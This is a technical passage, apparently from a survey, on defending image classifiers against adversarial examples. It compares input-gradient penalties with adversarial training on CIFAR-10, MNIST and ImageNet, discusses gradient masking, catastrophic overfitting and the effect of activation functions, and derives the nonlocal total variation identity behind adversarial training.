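1. Pass a batch of images through the network and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the pixels to get ∇ℓ(x), and keep a record of every operation.
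3. Take the dual norm for each image, average over the batch, multiply by ε and add the ordinary loss.
4. Backpropagate from this sum to the weights, through the operations of both earlier passes.

The last step takes the most computation because it requires computing how each weight affects the gradient at the pixels. Oberman explains that in deep networks these mixed derivatives lead to very large matrix multiplications. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) still lists extra memory and numerical instability as drawbacks, and instead tracks the derivatives forward through the layers.

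Networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, are piecewise linear in their input. When a weight update moves an image from one linear piece to another, the input gradient at that image jumps, and so does the penalty. Etmann argues that this causes little trouble in practice because training averages over batches of images.

Finlay and colleagues avoid the second-order pass with a finite difference, which estimates a slope from two nearby values:

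1. Compute ∇ℓ(x) with one ordinary backward pass.
2. Convert it into an attack direction d: the signs of its entries for ℓ∞ attacks, or the gradient divided by its length for ℓ2 attacks.
3. Treat d as a constant from here on.
4. Compute the loss again at x + hd, with h = 0.001.
5. Use (ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h as the estimate of the dual norm.
6. Average over the batch, multiply by ε, add the ordinary loss and update the weights with one more ordinary backward pass.

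With an ℓ∞ direction, the step of 0.001 changes each pixel by about a quarter of a level on the 0–255 scale. A much shorter step would magnify the rounding error from subtracting two nearly equal losses.

Written out, the objective for one image is

(1 − ε/h) ℓ(x) + (ε/h) ℓ(x + hd).

If h = ε, the first term disappears and the objective becomes that of one-step adversarial training. With ε = 0.01 and h = 0.001, the objective is ten times the loss at the shifted image minus nine times the loss at the original. The two methods differ only in where they measure the rise in the loss. The penalty measures the slope right next to the image and extrapolates it, while adversarial training measures the rise across the whole budget, including the effect of any curvature.

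*Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) timed a version of this method that squares the norm and uses h = 0.01. It was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10. On one graphics processor, CIFAR-10 training took 2.1 hours without a defence, 5.1 to 5.2 hours with the penalty, and 10.8 to 12.1 hours with seven-step adversarial training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the penalty increased training time on four processors from 20 hours to 33 or 34.

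### The 2018 experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Finlay and colleagues tested the penalty on ResNeXt networks, a family of deep image classifiers. They used four attacks: PGD in the ℓ2 norm; a repeated version of FGSM; the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the network's gradients rather than those of the training loss; and the Boundary attack, which uses only the predicted class. AutoAttack did not yet exist. The median distance in the table is the size of change at which attacks had succeeded on half the test images. Some runs add a Lipschitz term, weighted by λ, that penalises the largest gradient in each batch.

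| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean error | Median ℓ2 distance | Error at ℓ2 0.1 | Error at ℓ∞ 8/255 | Mean loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.07% | 0.09 | 54.0% | 100% | 1.90 |
| ℓ1 penalty, as FGSM training | 3.87% | 0.19 | 23.3% | 92.7% | 1.10 |
| ℓ2 penalty, ε = 0.01 | 3.58% | 0.30 | 13.5% | 98.3% | 0.59 |
| ℓ2 penalty, ε = 0.01, with λ = 0.1 | 4.13% | 0.31 | 12.5% | 98.1% | 0.55 |
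| ℓ2 penalty, ε = 0.1, with λ = 0.1 | 5.37% | 0.48 | 10.3% | 91.6% | 1.19 |
| ℓ2 penalty, ε = 0.1, with λ = 1 | 5.98% | 0.52 | 11.0% | 93.7% | 1.02 |

With ε = 0.01, the ℓ2 penalty more than tripled the median distance and also lowered the clean error. The network classified only 49 more of the 10,000 clean test images correctly, so a different random start might change that gain. The network still failed almost completely at the standard ℓ∞ budget, which allows 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. Its median ℓ∞ distance rose from 0.0027 to 0.0090, or from about 0.7 to 2.3 steps.

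The results do not clearly support the derivation's conclusion that the ℓ1 penalty is the right one for ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ1 run had lower error than the ℓ2 run at 8/255, but its median ℓ∞ distance was shorter (0.0056 versus 0.0090).

The first-order expansion also gives a rough estimate of the distance an attacker must move an image. If the network's answer changes once the loss reaches ℓ₀, that distance is about (ℓ₀ − ℓ(x)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖*, so a gradient one third as large should triple it. The ℓ2 run with ε = 0.01 fits this well, since its mean gradient fell by a factor of 3.2 and its median distance rose by a factor of 3.3. Finlay and colleagues conclude that the median distance is inversely proportional to total variation, but this does not hold at their stronger settings. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1, with λ = 0.1 in both runs, doubled the mean gradient on test images, yet the distance grew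 by half. Perhaps the more robust network changes its output gradually and so has some slope at the images, while a less robust one is flat there and then drops steeply. If so, the mean gradient at the images is a poor way to rank networks for robustness.

The Lipschitz term did little for typical CIFAR-10 images. With ε = 0.01, it cut the largest loss gradient on the test set from 32 to 4, but the median distance moved only from 0.30 to 0.31. It helped more on CIFAR-100, where the ℓ2 penalty raised the median distance from 0.047 to 0.086 and adding the Lipschitz term raised it to 0.112. Clean error rose slightly, from 21.2% to 21.6% with the ℓ2 penalty and 21.7% with both terms. Under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of just 1/255, CIFAR-100 error was 81.5% without a defence, 61.7% with the ℓ2 penalty and 55.9% with both terms.

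Finlay and colleagues also tried to use large gradients to detect attacks. Attacks on the loss tend to move images to where the gradient is large, so the researchers rejected every image at which the gradient of the network's output exceeded a threshold. This rejected 6% of clean images, 96% of PGD images and all images from the Boundary and standard Carlini–Wagner attacks. They then built a Carlini–Wagner attack that also keeps the gradient small, and the detector caught only 22% of its images. To avoid detection, this attack had to change the images more, with a median ℓ2 distance of 0.81 compared with 0.34 for the standard version.

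### What the comparison with adversarial training leaves open

Finlay and colleagues compare their network with ε = λ = 0.1 to the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, their network has 91.6% error and the adversarially trained network has 54.2%. Their network does better at an ℓ2 budget of 100/255 (about 0.39), with 37.2% error against roughly 90%, and on clean images, with 5.4% against 12.8%.

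Each network does better in the norm it was trained for. Mądry and colleagues trained only against ℓ∞ attacks and tested ℓ2 attacks as an extra. A fair ℓ2 comparison would need a network adversarially trained against ℓ2 attacks, and a fair ℓ∞ comparison would need a gradient penalty in the ℓ1 norm at a comparable strength. Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 also aims for correct answers across a wide region around each image, whereas the penalty aims only for a small slope at the image itself. The first target is harder and probably reduces clean accuracy more, so the gap between 5.4% and 12.8% does not show that the penalty gains more robustness for the accuracy lost. The two networks also have different architectures.

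The figure of roughly 90% is doubtful. Finlay and Oberman later trained a network with the settings of Mądry and colleagues and measured how far attacks had to move its test images. The mean ℓ2 distance was 0.74, nearly twice the budget at which attacks reportedly succeeded on roughly 90% of images.

### Total variation against Tikhonov regularization

Li, Tai and Yang (2021), in *Generalization Error Analysis of Neural networks with Gradient Based Regularization*, put the penalty on the outputs. For a network with outputs φ₁ to φₖ, one for each class, they add

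α × (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ |∇φⱼ(xᵢ)|

to the training loss, where N is the number of training images. Their Tikhonov version squares each gradient norm. Both versions compute the gradients by backpropagation, and Li and colleagues name the cost as the main obstacle to using them on large problems.

They also prove a bound on how close training comes to the ideal solution. It compares the penalised loss of the trained network, averaged over the whole data distribution, with the lowest value that any function could reach. With high probability the gap is at most

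A / m^(γ/2) + B / √N + 2δ.

Here m is the size of the network, and δ is how far training stops short of the best weights. A and γ describe how well networks can approximate the ideal function, and B grows with m. The journal version, Li, Tai and Yang (2022), calls the three parts the approximation, quadrature and optimization errors.

For networks with one hidden layer of m neurons, the approximation part shrinks roughly as 1/√m, while the quadrature part grows as √(m/N). Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best balance is m ≈ √N, and the gap then shrinks as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many images. The constants are too large for the bound to be informative for a real dataset. With 100 neurons, one factor in the approximation part already exceeds 17, and it is multiplied by others.

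The one-layer result also assumes that the ideal solution is continuous and fairly smooth. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a poor fit for total variation, whose solutions are often discontinuous. Tikhonov solutions are smoother, and the theory has a stronger result for them. With a squared-error loss, it bounds the distance between the trained function and the ideal one, including the difference between their gradients. Neither result bounds the error under adversarial attack.

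A third penalty compares training images with each other instead of computing gradients. In this graph version of total variation, each image is a node, and the penalty adds up |φ(xⱼ) − φ(xᵢ)| over linked pairs. Li and colleagues link images that have the same label, instead of using the distance between images as is usual, because that distance is a poor indicator of what the images show. The penalty pulls together the outputs for all images of a class, but it does not measure how the output changes near any one image.

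They tested the methods on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, with either 100 or 10,000 training images. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then under PGD. Adversarial logit pairing, the last method, penalises the difference between a network's outputs for an image and for its attacked copy.

| Method | MNIST, 100 images | MNIST, 10,000 | Fashion-MNIST, 100 | Fashion-MNIST, 10,000 |
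|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 78.5% / 15.7% | 98.1% / 20.8% | 67.9% / 18.6% | 88.8% / 11.6% |
| Total variation | 83.7% / 39.9% | 98.2% / 84.0% | 69.4% / 35.0% | 88.7% / 40.1% |
| Tikhonov | 83.4% / 38.4% | 98.4% / 83.9% | 69.0% / 35.5% | 88.2% / 36.4% |
| Graph total variation | 85.9% / 20.0% | 98.7% / 15.5% | 71.9% / 4.4% | 87.5% / 0.5% |
| Adversarial training | 81.9% / 32.3% | 98.3% / 27.1% | 68.6% / 22.4% | 89.0% / 23.6% |
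| Adversarial logit pairing | 82.6% / 47.9% | 98.1% / 90.1% | 69.0% / 51.4% | 87.0% / 72.9% |

With 100 MNIST training images, the total-variation penalty raised clean accuracy by five points and more than doubled accuracy under PGD. With 10,000 images, the gain in clean accuracy nearly disappeared, while the gain under attack grew. The penalty seems to help clean accuracy mainly when data are scarce and the network would otherwise overfit.

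Total variation and Tikhonov regularization performed almost equally well, differing by less than four points throughout the table. In theory they treat a steep change between classes very differently, but both penalties here are computed only at the training images, so they may be little affected by the places where the output changes class. The graph version had the best clean accuracy of the penalties in the table in three of the four settings, but under PGD it often did worse than no regularization. Agreement between distant images of the same class evidently does not protect the small neighbourhood that an attacker searches.

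Li and colleagues also used two attacks that do not need the network's gradients. The one-pixel attack changes a single pixel, and the transfer attack trains a substitute network on the target's outputs and runs PGD on the substitute. With 100 MNIST images, total variation raised accuracy from 37.8% to 66.8% under the one-pixel attack and from 38.6% to 61.2% under the transfer attack. Both accuracies are higher than its 39.9% under PGD, as one would expect if PGD had useful gradients to follow. The results for adversarial logit pairing look more suspicious, because on Fashion-MNIST with 10,000 images its accuracy was 72.9% under PGD but only 24.3% under the transfer attack. An attack with full access to the network should not be so much weaker than one without it, so gradient masking may explain part of adversarial logit pairing's lead.

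The PGD results have two weaknesses. Li and colleagues do not state the attack budget, so readers cannot compare their results with those of other papers. Their adversarial training baseline is also weak. It reached 27.1% on MNIST with 10,000 images, whereas the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained on the full dataset, kept 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts and ε = 0.3. Total variation beat adversarial training in all four settings of the table, but the comparison did not use adversarial training at its best.

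## Whether gradient penalties hold up against strong attacks

An input-gradient penalty depends only on the slope of the loss at each training image, but an attacker can move a finite distance from that image. If the loss curves upwards within the attack budget, the penalty can be close to zero while an attack still succeeds. For years, tests on large datasets did little to counter this objection. ImageNet results from 2024 are much better, though they depend heavily on the activation function, which each neuron applies to its input.

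### Slope at the image and loss at a distance

Suppose the loss at distance d from an image, in the most harmful direction, is 0.05 + 50d². The slope at the image is zero, so the penalty is zero. But at distance 0.2, the attack's limit, the loss has risen by 50 × 0.2² = 2, and the network's probability for the correct class has dropped from 95% to 13%. Estimating the slope with a finite difference helps only a little. A step of 0.001 gives a slope of 0.05, which predicts a rise of 0.01 over the full distance of 0.2, and a step of 0.01 predicts a rise of 0.1. Only a step of the full 0.2 gives the true rise of 2, and the penalty then becomes one-step adversarial training.

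Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, split the change in the loss into a part that the gradient predicts and a part that it misses. For every change δ within the budget,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x),

where γ is the largest error of the straight-line approximation anywhere within the budget. In the example, the first term is 0 and γ is 2. A gradient penalty limits only the first term, so it protects the network only if something else keeps γ small.

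Curvature in the loss does not alone prevent PGD from finding adversarial examples. For an image with 3,072 values, PGD's random start typically moves only about 1% as far in the harmful direction as the full ℓ∞ attack can, but in the example the slope there is already 0.2, which is enough for PGD to follow. Gradient masking requires a different shape, such as a loss that is flat up to distance 0.15 and then climbs by 2 before distance 0.2. The penalty is again zero, but now PGD has no slope to follow from its starting point. A loss that bends up and down over short distances has a similar effect, because the gradient at one point poorly predicts the loss nearby.

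ReLU networks can produce such shapes because their slope changes abruptly where two linear pieces meet. Penalising the curvature at the image does not prevent this. *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that for a ReLU network with two classes, the largest curvature of the loss is p(1 − p)‖∇m‖², where p is the probability of the correct class and m is the score difference. The scores are linear around the image, so all of this curvature comes from converting them into probabilities, and the formula contains no information about the next change in slope. Like the loss gradient, the curvature also shrinks when the network merely becomes more confident.

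### How one-step adversarial training collapses

One-step adversarial training relies on the same straight-line approximation, which is exact only if the gradient is constant within the budget. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measured how close the gradient is to constant using gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. This cosine is 1 for a linear loss and about 0 when the two gradients are unrelated.

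In one experiment, a network was trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. At first, FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Around epoch 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

Shorter steps help because a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over a shorter distance. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion stopped training before the collapse, reducing the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 raised accuracy under PGD from 36.4% to 45.4%. Starting FGSM from a random point, a common remedy, gave 45.6%, which they attribute to the smaller average change to the input. Even with a random start, training worked only up to a budget of 9/255 and ended with 0% accuracy under PGD at 10/255.

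The collapsed network has learned to resist one step length. Teymourian and colleagues attacked such a network, trained with FGSM steps of 8/255, and found that a step of 2/255 lowered its accuracy far more than a step of 6/255. The decision boundary had wrapped around both the original image and the FGSM image, leaving a misclassified region between them. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, FGSM training ended with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack.

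Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse at much finer intervals. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The FGSM and PGD directions, which had been similar, became perpendicular. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, so a weak iterative attack would not have revealed the failure.

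Pan also explains why training does not reverse the collapse. A running average of the network's weights stayed robust throughout. Pan interpolated linearly from these averaged weights to the collapsed ones, measuring the training objective and the robustness along the way. The objective varied by at most 7.5%, while 69–77% of the robustness disappeared. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust solution.

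More attack steps during training produce a straighter loss surface. Qin and colleagues measured a γ of about 10 at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 after training with one or two PGD steps, and about 0.1 with four or more. The later steps start from new points within the budget, so the network can no longer reduce its training loss by bending the surface between the image and a single attack point.

### The 2019 tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

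Finlay and Oberman set out to show that a gradient penalty can work without gradient masking. They squared the gradient norm, which follows from a different model of the attacker. In this model, the attacker can move any distance r rather than staying within a fixed budget, but r²/(2δ) is subtracted from the resulting increase in loss. If the loss rises linearly with slope g, the attacker does best by moving a distance δg, for a net gain of δg²/2. The squared penalty is a sampled form of Tikhonov regularization, not of total variation.

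They attacked 1,000 test images with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the Boundary attack and LogBarrier, which does not rely on the slope near the original image. For each image they kept the closest adversarial example that any attack found. The table gives their ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% |
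| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.5% | 24.9% | 70.4% |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 1 | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% |

The 58.7% error at 8/255 is a large improvement on the unsquared penalties of 2018, which left the error above 90%. Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about five percentage points more robust than their best network, but say it takes more than twice as long. The five-point gap matches the comparison with the network adversarially trained at 2/255. That network also made fewer errors on clean images, so the penalty's only advantage over it was faster training. The network adversarially trained at 8/255 is nearly 13 points more robust than their best network, but its error on clean images is much higher.

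PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but another attack did for a significant share, so using PGD alone would have overstated the robustness. Finlay and Oberman also used the Boundary attack, which needs no gradients. This makes severe gradient masking unlikely, though they did not yet have AutoAttack.

They also tried to predict robustness from the gradient. An image is safe at budget ε if

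ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖* + ω(ε) ≤ ℓ₀,

where ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the straight-line approximation underestimates the loss at any image, and ℓ₀ is the loss below which the answer is certainly correct. This condition makes the slope objection precise, since a small gradient does not help if ω(ε) is large. But ω(ε) is hard to measure. With λ = 1, the condition put the error at 8/255 at no more than 55.3%, and the attacks then achieved 58.7%. The estimate of ω(ε), which came from sampled images, must have been too low.

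On ImageNet, the gradient penalty gave useful protection only at a small attack budget. Finlay and Oberman counted an error when the correct label was not among the network's top five predictions. The penalty lowered this error from 90.2% to 52.8% at 2/255, but only from 98.9% to 95.9% at 8/255. They used the ℓ2 norm in the penalty although these were ℓ∞ attacks, and they lacked the resources to run multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet for comparison.

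### Gradient-norm regularization on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, returned to the unsquared ℓ1 penalty. They trained a Swin Transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates the patches through an attention mechanism. Their objective for each image is

0.8 ℓ(x) + 1.2 (ε/σ) ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, with ε = 4/255.

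They call this gradient-norm regularization. Averaged over the training images, its second term is the total-variation term of Finlay and colleagues, with the ℓ1 norm that follows from the first-order argument for ℓ∞ attacks. The constant σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. After dividing the objective by 0.8, the penalty has the weight that corresponds to an attack budget of 6/255, one and a half times the budget in the tests.

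Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from an ordinary pretrained network and trained it for another 100 epochs, computing the penalty by double backpropagation. They compared this with a leading adversarial training recipe that uses three PGD steps and also starts from a pretrained network. The robust accuracies in the table were measured with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | At 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
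|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

At 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, had slightly better clean accuracy, and took 63% as long per batch. It is faster because it needs about five passes through the network per batch, compared with eight for three-step adversarial training. Raising the penalty weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the loss weight to 0.6 increased robust accuracy to 52.5% but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

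The shortfall grows with the budget, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255, as expected from a penalty that depends only on the slope at the image. The two smaller gaps may understate the penalty's disadvantage, because the competing network was trained only for 4/255.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested budgets up to 32/255 using PGD with 100 steps, which takes less computation than AutoAttack. The accuracy gap between the penalised and adversarially trained networks stayed below ten points at every budget, though a small gap means little at the largest budgets, where both accuracies approach zero. Up to about 12/255, the penalised network's accuracy stayed at or above roughly 10%, around a hundred times the accuracy of guessing among 1,000 classes.

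The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet at 8/255. The penalty gave 77.7% clean accuracy and 39.6% under AutoAttack, while adversarial training gave 69.8% and 42.1%. But this adversarial training baseline is weak. It reached 48.9% under PGD, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 50.5% with a similar network and ten-step adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy. The ImageNet comparison is more convincing because the competing recipe was among the best available.

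### Why ReLU networks failed

Swin Transformers use GeLU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. To test how much smoothness matters, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with GeLU or SiLU, another smooth function. The replacement destroyed the network's accuracy, so they retrained it briefly and gave the ReLU version the same extra training. They then applied the penalty or adversarial training to each version for 50 epochs, keeping batch normalisation fixed to isolate the effect of the activation function.

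| Activation function | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack, 4/255 | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient penalty but by only one point with adversarial training. With ReLU, the penalty also ruined clean accuracy. This result limits Etmann's argument that jumps in a ReLU network's gradient matter little because training averages over many images. Averaging may be enough for a mild penalty, but it wasn't at the strength needed to compete with adversarial training.

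A single neuron with output max(0, x − t) shows the difficulty. If the image is at x = 0 and the kink is at t = 0.01, the slope at the image is 0 but becomes 1 after a tiny step. Moving the kink slightly does not change the slope at the image, so the penalty does not push the kink further away. If softplus, the smooth function log(1 + e^(x−t)), replaces the ReLU, the slope at the image is about 0.50 when t = 0.01 and 0.12 when t = 2. The penalty can then push the bend away, because with a smooth activation the slope at the image also depends on nearby bends.

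Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also report that even smooth networks lost their accuracy when trained with a high initial learning rate or an optimiser that does not adapt its step sizes. The gradient norm changes drastically at the start of training, which may be another reason earlier attempts at strong gradient penalties failed.

Smooth activation functions also help adversarial training, for a related reason. The experiments in *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) changed only how a ResNet-50 computes its gradients in the backward pass, and better gradients improved robustness whether the attack or the weight update used them. But the smoothest function is not necessarily the best. According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), adversarial training gives the most robust networks when the activation function's largest second derivative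 is between 4 and 10. GeLU and SiLU curve too gently to fall in this range, with values of about 0.8 and 0.5. It is an open question whether the same range suits gradient penalties.

### Checks for masking and the remaining gap

Since small gradients can mislead gradient-based attacks, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks on the penalised Swin Transformer at 4/255:

- AutoAttack, which includes an attack without gradients, lowered accuracy to 51.6%, compared with about 54% for PGD with 100 steps.
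- Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points.
- Adding two more attacks, one of which uses a loss that is insensitive to the scale of the scores, raised it by 0.08 points.
- Adversarial images made for the adversarially trained network were less harmful, leaving 63.6% accuracy.
- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew.

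A network with strong masking would probably have failed at least one of these checks. For example, attacks transferred from another network would often have worked better than direct ones, or the attack with a different loss would have caused many more errors. The checks do not include an adaptive attack, which is a new attack designed for this particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues showed that adaptive attacks often succeed where standard ones fail. But many of the defences they defeated added extra components to the network, while a gradient penalty changes only the weights.

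The penalised network also avoided the collapse seen in one-step adversarial training. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the same Swin Transformer with FGSM and a random start, it collapsed after epoch 43. By epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.8% under 100-step PGD. A likely reason is that an FGSM-trained network can lower its training loss by bending the loss surface down at the attack point, whereas a low loss at any particular distance from the image does not reduce the gradient penalty.

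The penalised network falls behind the adversarially trained one away from the images, as the slope objection predicts. At the images themselves, the two networks have nearly the same average gradient norm and curvature. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues followed the loss from each image towards its adversarial counterpart. Very close to the image, the penalised network had the lower loss. Further out, its gradient and curvature grew faster, and its loss rose above that of the adversarially trained network. Within the perturbation budget, the average deviation of its loss from a straight line was more than twice that of the adversarially trained network, though still about 190 times smaller than that of the ordinary network.

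Directly penalising the gap between the loss and its linear approximation can make a network more robust. Qin and colleagues search within the perturbation budget for the point where this gap is largest, then penalise both the gap there and the rise in loss that the gradient predicts. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their network's accuracy fell from 56.4% under a weak attack to 52.8% under a very strong one. For an adversarially trained network with the same architecture and activation function, it fell from 57.9% to 49.8%. The search needs gradient steps away from the image for every batch, so the method is more complex than a penalty that uses only the original images.

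### Gradients that follow image edges

Robust and ordinary networks also differ in where their gradients are large. In the ordinary Swin Transformer, the gradient tends to be larger in flat regions of the image than at edges. The correlation between gradient size and edge strength (both on a logarithmic scale) is −0.44 in this network, compared with +0.57 in both the penalised and the adversarially trained network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues asked whether aligning gradients with edges would make a network robust without penalising gradient size.

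They computed an edge map of each image from its horizontal and vertical brightness changes. They then trained the network to increase the cosine similarity between this map and the gradient of one class score, usually for a class to which the network assigned a high probability. Cosine similarity depends on the gradient's direction but not its size. The resulting network reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Under the same attack, ordinary training gives 0% and adversarial training gives 56.1%.

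Two other versions failed. Aligning the gradient of the loss instead of a class score made no progress in 27 epochs. Aligning the gradient's absolute value produced edge-like pictures but no robustness, because the network learned gradients that changed sign rapidly from pixel to pixel.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues see the successful version as evidence that image-like gradients directly cause robustness. The result shows that a network can gain substantial robustness without explicit control of the gradient's size. But it does not fully separate the effect of the gradient's direction from that of its size, because training for one can change the other. Total variation measures only size, so it does not explain this result on its own.

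### Tests of related defences since 2025

Three later works test defences related to the gradient penalty, although none repeats the ImageNet experiment. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises a norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of gradients of all the network's outputs. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the penalty improved clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM and PGD. These two attacks are a weaker test than AutoAttack because gradient masking can make both fail.

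*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) shows how misleading standard gradient attacks can be. Its defence acts on the gradient of the cross-entropy loss but does not penalise the gradient's size. The defended networks strongly resisted standard gradient attacks, yet their accuracy was near zero under a version of PGD that uses a different loss. Adding a penalty on the spread of the class scores removed much of this weakness but also reduced resistance to the standard attacks somewhat. For the penalised Swin Transformer, by contrast, an attack with the same alternative loss made almost no difference.

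Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, test the slope objection more directly. They use the pattern of active neurons at an unmodified image to compute a few directions in which the network is especially sensitive, and penalise its response along them. Like a gradient penalty, this uses only local information. They tested the method with AutoAttack on MNIST, measuring each ℓ2 change as a fraction of the image's ℓ2 norm. Their networks were as robust as those from 40-step adversarial training for changes of up to 1.2%, and as robust as those from three-step adversarial training for changes of up to 2%. They were less robust than those networks for larger changes, which Johnson and Rim attribute to the attack moving the image out of the region where the network is linear around it. Adversarial training with 40 PGD steps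 took 8.7 times as much computation as their method.

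## The nonlocal total variation hidden in adversarial training

Bungert and colleagues found that adversarial training of binary classifiers already contains a nonlocal total variation penalty. This penalty replaces the gradient with the largest harmful change in the output within distance ε, so it covers the whole attack budget, not only the slope at each image. The result holds exactly for every ε, without a first-order approximation.

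### The identity and its proof

Let A be the set of inputs for which the classifier answers 1, and A^c the set for which it answers 0. As before, ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the densities of the two classes and add up to the density of all inputs. Write ρ₀(A) for the share of all inputs that belong to class 0 and lie in A. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its average, the clean risk, is 1 minus the clean accuracy:

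R(A) = ρ₀(A) + ρ₁(A^c).

The attacker can move each input by less than ε. Let A^ε be the enlarged region, which contains every point less than ε from A. The proof takes five steps:

1. An attacker can make the classifier answer 1 on a class-0 input exactly when some point of A is within reach, so exactly when the input lies in A^ε.
2. In the same way, an attacker can make it answer 0 on a class-1 input exactly when the input lies in (A^c)^ε.
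3. The adversarial risk, the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under the best possible attack, is therefore R_ε(A) = ρ₀(A^ε) + ρ₁((A^c)^ε).
4. Each enlarged region consists of the original region and a strip around it, so ρ₀(A^ε) = ρ₀(A) + ρ₀(A^ε \ A), and likewise for class 1.
5. Adding the two classes gives R_ε(A) = R(A) + ρ₀(A^ε \ A) + ρ₁((A^c)^ε \ A^c).

The last two terms are the probability of the two strips. Dividing this probability by ε gives the nonlocal perimeter Per_ε(A), and the identity becomes

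R_ε(A) = R(A) + ε Per_ε(A).

The proof works for any distance metric and for a finite set of training images. It doesn't require ε to be small or the data to have a smooth density. Unlike the weighted boundary length, the nonlocal perimeter measures the strips themselves, so a small pocket contributes the whole volume from which an attacker can reach it.

It also does not count any stretch of boundary that stays at least ε away from all correctly classified inputs, however long or crooked, so it does not penalise the extra bends that a robust boundary may need to stay clear of the data.

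The attack budget ε appears twice in the penalty, as its weight and as the width of the strips. Raising ε therefore increases the penalty's weight and also changes which boundaries it favours.

### Two overlapping classes on a line

Suppose that class 0 has density 0.5 between 0 and 1, and class 1 has density 0.5 between 0.8 and 1.8. The classes overlap between 0.8 and 1, where both are equally likely. If the classifier is right everywhere else, its clean risk is 0.10 however it labels the overlap. Let ε be 0.05.

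A classifier that switches once from 0 to 1, at 0.9, misclassifies class-0 inputs between 0.9 and 1 and class-1 inputs between 0.8 and 0.9. Each group makes up 0.05 of the data. An attacker can also cause errors on class-0 inputs between 0.85 and 0.9 and class-1 inputs between 0.9 and 0.95, which adds 0.025 for each class and brings the adversarial risk to 0.15.

Now let the classifier switch three times, answering 1 between 0.8 and 0.9, 0 between 0.9 and 1, and 1 above that. The clean risk is still 0.10, but each switch exposes another 0.05 of the data.

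| Classifier | Clean risk | ε × nonlocal perimeter | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch at 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| Three switches at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.250 |
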